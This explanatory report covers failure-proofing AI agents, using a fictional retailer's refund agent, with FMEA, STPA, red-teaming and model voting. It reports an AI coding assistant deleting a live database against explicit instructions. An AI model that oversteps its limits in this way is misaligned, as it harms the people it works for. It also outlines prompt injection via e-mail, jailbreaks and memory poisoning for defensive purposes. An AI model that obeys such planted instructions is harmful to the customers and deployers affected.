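# Failure-proofing AI systems in organisations: failure prediction, redundancy, adversarial testing and red-teaming

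## What it means to failure-proof a deployed AI system

Failure-proofing an AI system is the work an organisation does to prevent failures and limit the damage from those that still happen. The term is too strong, because nobody knows how to rule out every failure of a system built around a language model. In practice, people predict how the system can fail, build in backups and second checks, measure how it handles inputs meant to cause failure, and ask others to try to break it. Small organisations rarely have staff for any of this, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University points out that most published guidance implicitly assumes abundant resources.

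A fictional household appliance retailer with 40 employees uses an AI support agent to handle 5,000 customer conversations a month. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, which are software functions that its model can call. This one reads incoming e-mail, looks up order records and can issue refunds of up to 200 euros. The retailer rents the agent's language model from an AI company and accesses it over the internet.

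### What the system consists of

In this example, the provider is the AI company, which makes the model and offers it to others. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or products. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the EU's AI Act, also counts a firm as a provider if it develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. A retailer that assembles its own agent may therefore also be a provider under the Act and have a provider's legal duties.

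Besides the model, the AI system includes the retailer's written instructions to it, the order database, the inbox, the refund function, any filters on inputs and outputs, and the employees who take over when the agent passes a customer on. Most of these other parts belong to the deployer, and all of them can fail while the model works perfectly. For example, the instructions may still contain last year's returns policy, or the refund function may time out after it has paid, so that the agent tries again and refunds the customer twice.

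If a customer's refund never arrives, the AI agent handling it may have sent the payment service an order number it made up, or the number may have been right and the payment service down. The customer sees the same thing either way. A better model would make invented order numbers less likely but wouldn't prevent the outage.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, collected 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub. They attributed 51.7 percent to the agent's own behaviour, 47.5 percent to conditions outside it, and the remaining ten episodes to a mixture of the two. Failures of external services and tools were the largest single type, at 26.3 percent. In the study's other 397 failures, taken from research papers, that type made up only 2.8 percent, and errors of planning and perception were far more common.

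Neither collection shows how often agents fail in use, as Li and colleagues warn. A broken connection produces an error message and then a bug report, but a polite, wrong answer about a warranty often produces neither, so the GitHub figures probably understate bad answers. Even so, the figures suggest that choosing a good model is not enough to failure-proof a system.

### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure is an outage, which everyone notices. If the provider's servers or the retailer's connection to them goes down, someone else has to answer about 170 conversations a day.

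Wrong output is harder to spot. For example, the agent might quote the wrong returns period, or refund 180 euros when the customer was owed 80. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on simulated airline customer service, and incorrect charges and refunds were every model's most common rule violation. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. Worse failures have happened in real deployments. The paper cites a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database against explicit instructions, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

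An outage in one component can also lead to a wrong answer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 incidents in a single agent system, calls this "fail-plausible". An internal error leaks into the text the model is working from, and the model produces a reply that is coherent and fits the context but is false. In the retailer's case, the order lookup fails and the agent tells the customer that the washing machine left the warehouse yesterday.

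Deliberate attacks can also make a system fail. A user may find a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its rules forbid. An outsider may use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the system reads. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an assistant that summarises e-mail. A scammer sends a message containing a hidden command, and the assistant shows its user a malicious link. This works because language models often have trouble distinguishing their operator's instructions from the data they are processing. The retailer's agent reads incoming e-mail, so anyone who knows the support address can send it text.

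An AI system can fail because the task does not suit it, even when nothing is broken and nobody is attacking it. For example, a customer might ask a retailer's agent meant for orders and refunds whether he can wire in an induction hob himself, and get a fluent answer about electrical safety. Suitability also depends on whether a person checks the result. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when it works alone. CSET advises small firms to use AI to support their customer service staff instead of replacing them, and a retailer's agent that answers customers directly already goes further than that.

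*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorts fifteen failure modes by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, in the input and context, or in the surrounding operations. Sorting by remedy is more useful for a deployer. A contract with a second provider keeps the agent running through an outage but does not help the man with the hob. The same email may cause an honest misunderstanding and carry a hidden command, but clearer instructions help only with the misunderstanding and cannot be relied on to stop the attacker.

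### Why ordinary software testing falls short

A conventional refund form that passed a test yesterday will pass it today unless someone has changed the code or the data behind it. A language model can pass a test one day and fail it the next, partly because its output is random by design. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and scores every candidate for the next token. The system usually picks among the candidates at random, favouring high scores, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the system always picks the top candidate, so identical questions should get identical answers.

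Identical requests to an AI model often get different answers, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the result. On an ordinary machine, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the shape of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this shifts the last digits of the scores, so that two nearly tied candidates can change places. After that, the two answers may diverge. The computation may be repeatable for any given batch, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, but customers do not control which batch their request lands in.

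Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistently agents perform by running every task five times and scoring each one as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five give only 0.36. By this measure, consistency was low for all 15 models, the latest of them from mid-2026. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, a wider score that also covers how well agents cope with changed conditions and judge their own chances of success. Reliability improved moderately on a customer service simulation and hardly at all on a test of general assistant tasks. The results come from only these two benchmarks, and the customer service one had just 26 usable tasks. Some of the models also do not let users set the temperature, so part of their variation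 comes from random sampling. Even so, a single successful run is weak evidence that an agent can do a task dependably.

The inputs are open-ended too. A programmer can list what each field of a form may contain, but the agent accepts any text a customer writes, so testers can only try a sample. Small differences in wording matter. Most models in the same study coped well when a tool failed or returned an error, but they differed widely in how they handled a rephrased request, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription".

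A deployed model can also change without any action by the deployer. Programmers normally test a new version of a software component before choosing to adopt it, but *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that a provider can update a hosted model behind an unchanged address. To see how often this happens, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 such addresses for more than four months. Every hour they sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the scores for the first token of the reply. The scores vary even when the model hasn't changed, so they looked for lasting shifts, and found 37.

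These changes are only suspected, because the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier cases, two declined to give details and two did not reply. Of the 37 shifts, 34 affected models that anyone can download and many companies host, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 addresses. The risk seems to depend a good deal on which company the retailer rents from.

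### The four practices and their order

Failure prediction comes first. Before launch, people who know the system list its failure modes, the specific ways it can go wrong, and the harm each would do. The retailer's list might include "refunds the same order twice" and "obeys an instruction in a customer's e-mail". Bullwinkel and colleagues, who test Microsoft's AI products, similarly advise red-teamers to start from a possible harm and work backwards to the ways it could be caused.

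The list shows where redundancy is worth adding. Redundancy means having more than one component that can do or check the same job, such as a second model that takes over during an outage or an employee who reviews the larger refunds.

The deployer can test the whole system once the backups and checks are in place, because earlier tests would measure a different system from the one customers will use. In adversarial testing, the deployer runs a repeatable set of inputs designed to cause failure and measures how often the system fails. The retailer might send its agent 500 e-mails with hidden instructions and count the refunds that result, then send the same 500 again after the next change.

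Red-teaming is an open-ended exercise in which people, often with automated help, act as attackers or difficult users to find failures that nobody has listed. Many writers use "adversarial testing" and "red-teaming" interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because a fixed set of tests can only measure kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this point about safety benchmarks, which cover known harms, while their own team also explores unfamiliar ones. The team also plays ordinary users who run into trouble by accident, so the exercise is broader than a security test.

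Red-teaming usually makes most sense late in the sequence, because skilled people's time is expensive and a script can find the obvious faults. The organisation then adds the red team's findings to its list of failure modes and its stored tests, and the sequence starts again. A new model from the provider is also a reason to rerun the stored tests.

### Three things people call a guarantee

The strongest thing a vendor could mean by saying that an agent "will not" pay out a wrong refund is that this has been proved for all inputs. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) distinguishes proofs, which make "forall" claims, from tests, which make "exists" claims. In 2026 such proofs cover properties of some ordinary software, including the 123 open-source libraries in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), but not the open-ended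 behaviour of a language model. The library proofs cover only crashes at particular entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled machine, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and do not show that the libraries have no other bugs.

The retailer's obstacle is partly that correct behaviour is hard to define. Keles argues that correctness gets harder to pin down the closer software comes to its users, and nobody has a formula for the right reply to an annoyed customer. The refund limit is easier to verify. If ordinary code rejects every payment above 200 euros, a programmer can establish that the limit holds whatever the model writes, although the agent could still pay 150 euros to the wrong person or pay it ten times.

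A statistical bound is weaker but covers more of what the retailer cares about. For example, a test might show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 conversations end in a wrong refund. That result applies only to conversations like those in the sample and to the system as tested. It does not apply to attackers, who deliberately choose inputs that cause failures. At 5,000 conversations a month, a 1 percent rate would still mean 50 wrong refunds, which would cost 10,000 euros if each were a single payment at the limit.

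In the weakest sense, failure-proofing means having a record that testers looked for failures and found none. For example, two testers might spend three days trying to get a refund they aren't entitled to from the agent, and never succeed. This is useful to know, but it doesn't give a failure rate, and its value depends on the testers' skill and what they could access. If they used only the chat window, they didn't test the e-mail route.

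## Predicting how the system can fail

Before launch, the retailer has no failures of its own to learn from, so its staff have to imagine them. Engineers have two established methods for doing this systematically. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists how each part or step of a system could fail. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team goes through the commands that people and machines give each other and looks for circumstances in which each command would do harm. The most useful evidence on how well FMEA predicts failures comes from hospitals, which adopted it from the aerospace and car industries in the early 1990s.

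### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA is a table in which people who know the system list its functions and, for each function, the failure modes, their effects and their causes. They then score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection score means the failure is hard to notice, so 10 is the worst score on all three scales. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000. The team starts with the highest numbers, changes the system to reduce them, and scores those failure modes again.

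The scales need written definitions, or one person will score a failure 5 and another will score the same failure 8. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes two hospital teams that used an occurrence score of 5 for once every six months and 9 for once every three or four days. The retailer needs its own definitions, because a failure that occurs in one conversation out of 5,000 happens every month. In the invented scores below, an occurrence of 1 means nobody expects the failure, 2 means less than once a year, 5 means about once a month and 8 means several times a week.

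| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read e-mail | Obeys a hidden instruction | Other customers' records go to a stranger | Model treats text in the e-mail as a command | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Answer questions about returns | Quotes the wrong returns period | Annoyed customer, small goodwill payment | Last year's policy is still in the instructions | 3 | 8 | 6 | 144 |
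| Look up orders | Makes up a delivery date | Customer waits at home for nothing | Lookup fails and the model fills the gap | 4 | 5 | 7 | 140 |
| Issue refunds | Pays the same refund twice | Retailer loses up to 200 euros | Payment service times out after paying, and the agent tries again | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
| Pass cases to staff | Does not pass on a report of a smoking dryer | Possible fire | Instructions list no danger signs | 10 | 1 | 7 | 70 |

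To stop double refunds, a programmer could give each refund a unique number and have the payment service reject repeats. Occurrence would fall from 5 to 1 and the product from 100 to 20. Severity would stay at 5, because a double payment would still cost as much if it happened. For the e-mail row, a programmer could let the agent open only the sender's own orders. A hidden instruction could then be used to steal far less data, and severity might drop from 9 to 4. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a system only the data and powers its task requires.

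Predicting failures takes days rather than months if the team keeps the analysis simple. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, timed an analysis of lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. Seven people identified 36 failure modes in just under 30 hours of combined staff time, almost half of which the organiser spent alone preparing a first draft. Other radiotherapy departments reported spending up to 258 hours.

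### Why the product misleads

The hidden instruction and the wrong returns period both score 144. The hidden instruction is rare but could expose the retailer's whole customer list, while the wrong returns period comes up several times a week and leads only to a few apologies. A manager who went by the score alone would have no reason to deal with the hidden instruction first.

The tie comes from treating ranks as quantities. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so Shebl and colleagues argue that multiplying such scores is mathematically invalid. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products, and 24 different combinations of scores give 72. The same small change can also have uneven effects. Raising the severity of the data leak by one point takes its product from 144 to 160, while a one-point rise for the wrong returns period takes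 its product from 144 to 192.

The smoking dryer comes last in the table, although it is the only failure that could kill someone. Gilmore and Rowbottom had the same problem with "wrong patient", which got the highest possible severity score but ranked 31st of 36 because the team thought it unlikely and easy to catch. They recommend replacing the product of the scores with a three-digit code. To make the code, the team subtracts 1 from each score and writes the results side by side, severity first. The dryer becomes 906, the hidden instruction 817, the double refund 443, the invented delivery date 346 and the wrong returns period 275. This is a much more sensible order for the retailer to work in.

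Other teams use a colour grid. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) took one from British hospitals for *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*. It marks a rare failure with moderate consequences yellow and a likely catastrophe red, without multiplying scores. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), which adapts FMEA to sort the failures of AI agents already in use, still multiplies scores but also sends failures at the two most severe levels to a person.

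None of this helps if the scores are poor. When Gilmore and Rowbottom's colleagues separately scored 34 draft failure modes, their scores for half of the modes differed by more than five points on at least one scale. Often they had imagined different versions of the same failure, one mild and common, the other serious and rare. Splitting the failure into separate rows can solve this. For example, "wrong refund" covers both a customer who gets five euros too much and a thief who gets 200.

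Occurrence scores are least reliable for deliberate attacks. A hidden instruction that has never worked may work a hundred times in the week after somebody posts a successful example online. The 2 in the retailer's e-mail row is therefore little more than a guess, and it makes sense to rank attacks by severity until measurements give a better idea of how easily they succeed.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

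People who review a system part by part tend to consider how each part could act wrongly and overlook how it could fail to act. Shebl and colleagues compared their teams' lists of possible failures in the use of two antibiotics with incidents that staff had reported. Nine incidents were of kinds the teams had not listed, and seven of those were missed doses. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team overlooked delays and scans that nobody took, and they attributed this to discussions that had focused on mistaken actions.

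An analyst who uses STPA has to consider inaction every time. The method comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, who treats accidents as failures of control rather than chains of component failures. The retailer can apply the method's four stages to its refund function.

The team begins with losses, the outcomes that the people involved would not accept. For refunds, the retailer might lose money, or a customer might not get a refund they are owed. The team then identifies hazards. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One example is that the agent can pay for goods that nobody has checked. The system may be in that state for months before a thief notices, which gives the retailer time to find the hazard first.

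The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The manager sets the refund policy, the agent sends payment commands to the payment service, and the service returns a confirmation or an error. Warehouse staff record returned goods in the order database, which the agent reads. Drawing the diagram may already reveal a gap, for example that the manager gets no report of how much the agent has paid out today. Google, which teaches the method to its engineers, often finds that such feedback is missing or inadequate because developers put more thought into the commands.

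In the third stage the team takes each command and looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| How the command is unsafe | Example for the refund command |
|---|---|
| Not given | A customer sends back a faulty toaster and the agent never pays |
| Given wrongly | The agent pays 180 euros instead of 80, or pays into an account named in an e-mail |
| Wrong time or order | The agent pays before anyone has opened the returned parcel |
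| Wrong duration | The agent may refund recalled irons without a return, and keeps doing so after the recall ends |

A single payment has no duration, so the last example concerns a permission to pay.

Finally, the team works out how each unsafe command could happen. The agent may misjudge the case, or it may get false information or none. Its command may never arrive, or the payment service may carry it out wrongly. Suppose the order database marks a return as "received" as soon as the courier scans the label. The agent then pays the refund, as its instructions require, and a customer who posted an empty box gets 200 euros. The scanner, database, agent and payment service have all worked as designed, so a team that checked each one for faults could find nothing wrong.

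Google's engineers describe a real case of this kind in an article for USENIX, a computing association. An internal program cuts the computing quota of services that use less than their share. In 2021 it received a figure for one critical service that was much too low, and correctly calculated a smaller quota from it. The program delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could object, but it had not been set up to notify anyone. The cut then caused a significant outage. Klein, Barroso and Holtaus (2026), in *STPA for Software Workshop*, say that most of the outages nobody is looking for come from such interactions, though they are advertising a course on the method.

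FMEA can also catch these cases. The hospital teams analysed steps in a process as well as equipment, and the retailer could add "pays before anyone has opened the parcel" to its table if somebody thought of it. In STPA, analysts ask about timing for every command, even if nobody already suspects a problem.

### From analysis to enforceable rules

The results are most useful if they become rules that the model cannot break. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a calendar assistant that resolves clashes and e-mails the people affected. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, and the assistant moves a work meeting to make room. Its e-mail to the user's colleagues reveals the reason, even though no attacker is involved and each tool works as intended.

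Doshi and colleagues propose that a separate program check every action before the assistant carries it out. The program would forbid some actions, require others, allow safe ones without asking, and request confirmation for the rest. The retailer's version might refuse any payment to an account number that came from an e-mail, and require a ledger entry after each refund. It might allow refunds to the original card once warehouse staff have opened the parcel, and refer everything else to an employee. In a simplified mathematical model of the assistant, an exhaustive search of action sequences up to a fixed length found leaks only when the rules were absent. The researchers had not yet built the checking program for a real agent.

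### What STPA costs and has found

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. Finding the defects they identified earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. According to the USENIX article, later analyses each took weeks of engineers' time and found hundreds of ways in which systems could fail. These results are encouraging, but they are Google's own assessments, and it is easier to see that an analysis would have prevented an incident after the incident has happened. The article does not compare STPA with the same effort spent on another method.

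MIT PSAS's *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a set of slides, describes a smaller analysis of a training programme on generative AI, which took about 50 hours in total. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months. The presenters judged the results accurate but not exhaustive. However, Google found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop, mainly because they struggled to choose the right level of detail. The retailer's control structure should be easier to draw because it would have perhaps six boxes.

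Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI (the most capable models) by analysing a published outline of a safety argument for an AI company's internal agent. Mylius found technical, human and organisational causes of failure that the outline had not spelled out. The outline was not meant to be complete, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The exercise was also done on paper, without a real system's developers to correct the diagram. Even so, it points to a gap in practice, since the AI companies' safety frameworks that Mylius reviewed mentioned workshops and expert discussions but described no systematic way of identifying hazards.

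### Lists of known failures

Both methods depend on what the team can think of, and published lists of failures help them think of more. The team considers whether each listed failure could happen in its own system, and through which part. In 2025 Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy of failure modes in systems built from AI agents. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures new to agents from those already found in other AI systems. One entry is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in what an agent stores for later. The retailer would then need to find out whether its agent keeps notes between conversations, and who can influence them.

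Incident databases add cases that have actually happened. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names three that researchers often use: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and AIAAIC. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses and has a separate category, "issues", for harms that have yet to occur.

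Coverage varies too much for these collections to show how often failures occur. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. All three collections depend on public reports. A support agent that quotes the wrong returns period will rarely make the news, so the retailer will find few of its everyday failures in these collections.

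The databases are better at correcting a tendency to overlook malicious use. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined the documentation of about 460,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Malicious use made up 4 percent of the risks that developers mentioned, compared with more than 22 percent of the harms in the AI Incident Database. Part of the gap must come from the sources, since journalists like stories about scams and developers were describing models, not finished products. The gap is still a good reason for the retailer to include somebody who has dealt with refund fraud.

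Searching thousands of incidents by hand is impractical for a small team. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that takes a description of a new product and suggests the five most relevant of 2,034 incidents. It compares features such as the type of technology, the users and the setting, as well as the wording of the descriptions. A language model rated the tool's suggestions above those of a generic baseline in 86 percent of cases. The tool was also trained on relevance ratings from language models, so this figure mostly shows that language models rate its suggestions as relevant. The 21 people who tried the tool considered a broader range of risks and cited incidents more often to justify their judgements, but it is unknown whether their products later failed in those ways.

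### Letting a language model draft the analysis

STPA is tedious because the analyst must answer the same four questions about every command. A language model can write a first draft in minutes. It can also draft an FMEA, but *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, reports that models score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, and that people need to check the results. The retailer would do better to ask the model for possible failures and do the scoring itself.

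Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that such a drafting tool can itself fail. It may cite a safety standard that does not exist, write a requirement that nobody can test, such as "the system should be safe", or leave no record of which model and instructions produced the result. In a procedure they call meta-STPA, they applied STPA to this kind of tool and derived 29 rules for it. In their own tool, ordinary code creates an empty slot for each way each command could be unsafe, and the model has to fill the slot or explain why it does not apply, so the tool does not rely on the model to be thorough.

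When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of strong models produced 18 of the 21 rules about the content of an analysis and all eight about record-keeping and other safeguards, while a weaker pair produced 12 and three. Adding the content rules to the model's instructions raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 on 20 test prompts designed to provoke bad answers. A general request to be helpful, harmless and honest did not improve the score.

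Tetteh and colleagues also report an early result that disappeared when they repeated the experiment with randomness switched off, so a single impressive draft is weak evidence. Comparing drafts from two models is also difficult. In the first version of their comparison, the drafts appeared to disagree completely because the models had used different names for the same components. None of the main findings concerns failures that later happened in a real system, so a draft that is long, tidy and complete in form may still omit the failure that matters.

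### How many later failures such analyses foresee

No published study appears to have counted how many of an AI system's failures an earlier hazard analysis had predicted. Hospitals have made similar comparisons.

In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024) began with 23 failure modes from an existing analysis at a German hospital and collected staff reports for 15 months. Of the 133 relevant reports, 91 (68 percent) matched a failure mode already on the list. One common mistake, a missing or incorrect outline of an organ, accounted for 68 of these. The team added 16 failure modes based on the remaining reports, and these scored no lower for risk than the original ones.

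Two British studies compared their lists with incidents that had already happened and got similar results. Gilmore and Rowbottom's analysis covered 25 of 38 incidents (66 percent), and the teams in Shebl and colleagues' study had listed the type of incident in 13 of 22 cases (59 percent). Using past incidents probably makes an analysis look more accurate than it is, because staff may remember them when they write the list. All three studies also depend on what staff chose to report.

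The list of risks depends on the team and the method. Potts and colleagues had two similar groups analyse the same blood-thinning service on the same day. One group used a hospital version of FMEA for six hours and found 72 risks. The other spent two hours on structured brainstorming, answering "what if" questions about each step, and found 61. Fewer than half the risks on either list appeared on the other, and neither list overlapped much with what the service had learned from earlier incidents and interviews. For a small organisation, two short sessions with different people may well be a better use of time than one long session.

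The retailer has less experience to draw on than these hospitals, whose staff had worked with established procedures for years. Its agent is new, customers can write anything to it, and attackers will adapt to what they find. The retailer should expect to miss at least a third of what later goes wrong, and probably more. Kornek and colleagues' reporting system suggests an easy way to keep adding to the list. Staff who noticed a problem saw buttons for the known failure modes and one for a new issue. A trained colleague then checked whether each new issue belonged in the analysis. The retailer could give the same options to every employee who has to correct the agent.

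## Redundancy against wrong answers: second models, voting and human review

No analysis will foresee every failure, so the retailer also needs a way to catch wrong answers that nobody predicted. The usual way is redundancy, in which a second model, a program or a person checks the agent's work before it reaches the customer. This helps more when the checkers make different mistakes from the agent. A backup model for provider outages is a different kind of redundancy and doesn't catch wrong answers.

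### Four ways to add a check

Suppose a customer writes that her dishwasher arrived dented and asks for 120 euros back. With voting, the retailer sends her message and the order record to three models, and a short program carries out whatever decision at least two of them reach. Voting suits decisions with few possible outcomes, such as whether to pay and how much. It is awkward for written replies, because two correct replies rarely use the same words, so the program needs another model to judge whether they mean the same thing.

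A second model can also check the agent's draft decision against the returns policy and either approve it or flag it as probably wrong. This is cheaper than a three-way vote and works for written replies, but somebody has to deal with the flagged drafts.

A program that enforces fixed rules, like the one Doshi and colleagues propose, can also check each action. It is very predictable, but it can only use facts the retailer holds as data. It can compare 120 euros with the order total, but it cannot check whether the dishwasher is dented.

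Finally, an employee can approve an action before the agent takes it. An organisation can set rules for which actions need approval, and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. For example, the agent might issue a five-euro voucher on its own but need an employee's approval to send 180 euros to an unfamiliar bank account.

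### What voting could achieve

Suppose each of three models answers wrongly with probability p, and their errors are independent, so that an error by one model says nothing about whether the others are wrong too. The majority is wrong if exactly two models are wrong or if all three are. The chance that one particular pair is wrong and the remaining model right is p²(1 − p), and there are three possible pairs. The chance that all three are wrong is p³. The failure rate of the majority is therefore

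3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 2 percent, a single model gives the retailer's customers 100 wrong answers in 5,000 conversations. With voting, the formula gives a failure rate of about 0.12 percent, or about 6 wrong answers. The true figure might be lower, because two models that are both wrong about a refund may propose different amounts, and the program can then pass the case to an employee. Voting only helps if each model is right more than half the time. At an error rate of 60 percent, the majority would be wrong 65 percent of the time.

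However, some conversations are harder than others. In every case in the table below, a single model makes 100 errors a month, and the cases differ only in how those errors are spread across conversations. Within any one conversation, the three models still err independently.

| Where a single model's 100 errors fall | Wrong answers after voting |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all 5,000 conversations | 6 |
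| In 1,000 conversations, each with a 10 percent chance of error | 28 |
| In 200 conversations, each with a 50 percent chance of error | 100 |
| In 125 conversations, each with an 80 percent chance of error | 112 |

If the errors come from a small number of very hard conversations, voting makes matters slightly worse.

A common-mode failure occurs when several supposedly separate components fail on the same input or from the same cause. The cause may lie outside the models. If a customer returns an empty box, three models that read the same misleading order database will all vote for the refund, and a rule that requires the status "received" will also approve it. If an e-mail contains a hidden instruction, all three models will read it, and an attacker can keep rewording it until it works on two of them.

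### Programs that fail together

Software engineers had this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write separate programs from one specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs really fail independently. (Leveson is the engineer whose work later led to STPA.)

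Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

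Some of the shared failures came from the same gap in the programmers' geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. The shared faults turned up at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may improve reliability less than the theory predicts. They later stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined a single aspect of the method, the independence of failures.

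Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. When these were run on a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The cause was again a mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle.

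Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They conclude that the method is useful in practice. However, one terrible program, which failed 10,469 times, greatly raised the single-program average. Without it, that average would have been about 173. Two decent programs can outvote a terrible one, but voting can't correct a mistake they share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

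*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, so its results depend less on the quirks of any one problem. Twelve models wrote solutions in five programming languages. The researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests and let the rest vote in groups. Average reliability, meaning the share of problems with correct results on every test, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

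To separate the benefit of voting from the quality of the programs, they calculated how much of the possible gain each group achieved:

(reliability with voting − average reliability of the members) ÷ (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of the members)

The result was 0.44 when more than one model wrote the three programs in a group, and 0.27 when a single model wrote all three. Varying the instructions to the models made almost no difference. A retailer that runs the same model three times with differently worded prompts would therefore probably gain little from the vote.

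If errors were independent, voting would prevent 94 of the retailer's 100 wrong answers. If it achieved 0.44 of that gain, it would prevent about 41 and leave 59. Voting among three copies of one model would leave about 75. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, because nobody knows whether errors in customer conversations overlap as much as errors in contest programs. Nogueira and colleagues argue that errors are more likely to be independent in contest problems, since each has a precise specification and one correct behaviour. A returns policy usually leaves more room for models to misread it in the same way.

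### Why two similar experiments led to different advice

Ron and colleagues recommend voting, while Nogueira and colleagues advise organisations to test the strongest single model before they pay for a group. Yet both teams found that programs fail together far more often than chance would allow, and that voting still improves on the average program.

The two studies disagree because they compare the vote with different things. Ron and colleagues compare it with the average program. Nogueira and colleagues also compare it with the best single model, which reached a reliability of 0.98 alone, while the best combination, which included that model, reached 0.97. A vote could not beat the best missile programs either, since 27 of the 48 never failed.

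An organisation that knows which model is best for its own work should therefore use that model and spend the money for the other two on something else. If it cannot find out which is best, voting protects it from relying on a terrible one. The retailer is between these two cases, because it can compare three models on a few hundred old conversations, which should expose a terrible model but may not separate two good ones.

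How much voting helps also depends on which models are paired. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, the two models whose failures overlapped least achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. For one pair of weak models, a vote among five programs did worse than the programs did on average. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, so a vote is likely to help least with unusual requests.

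### How alike language models' mistakes are

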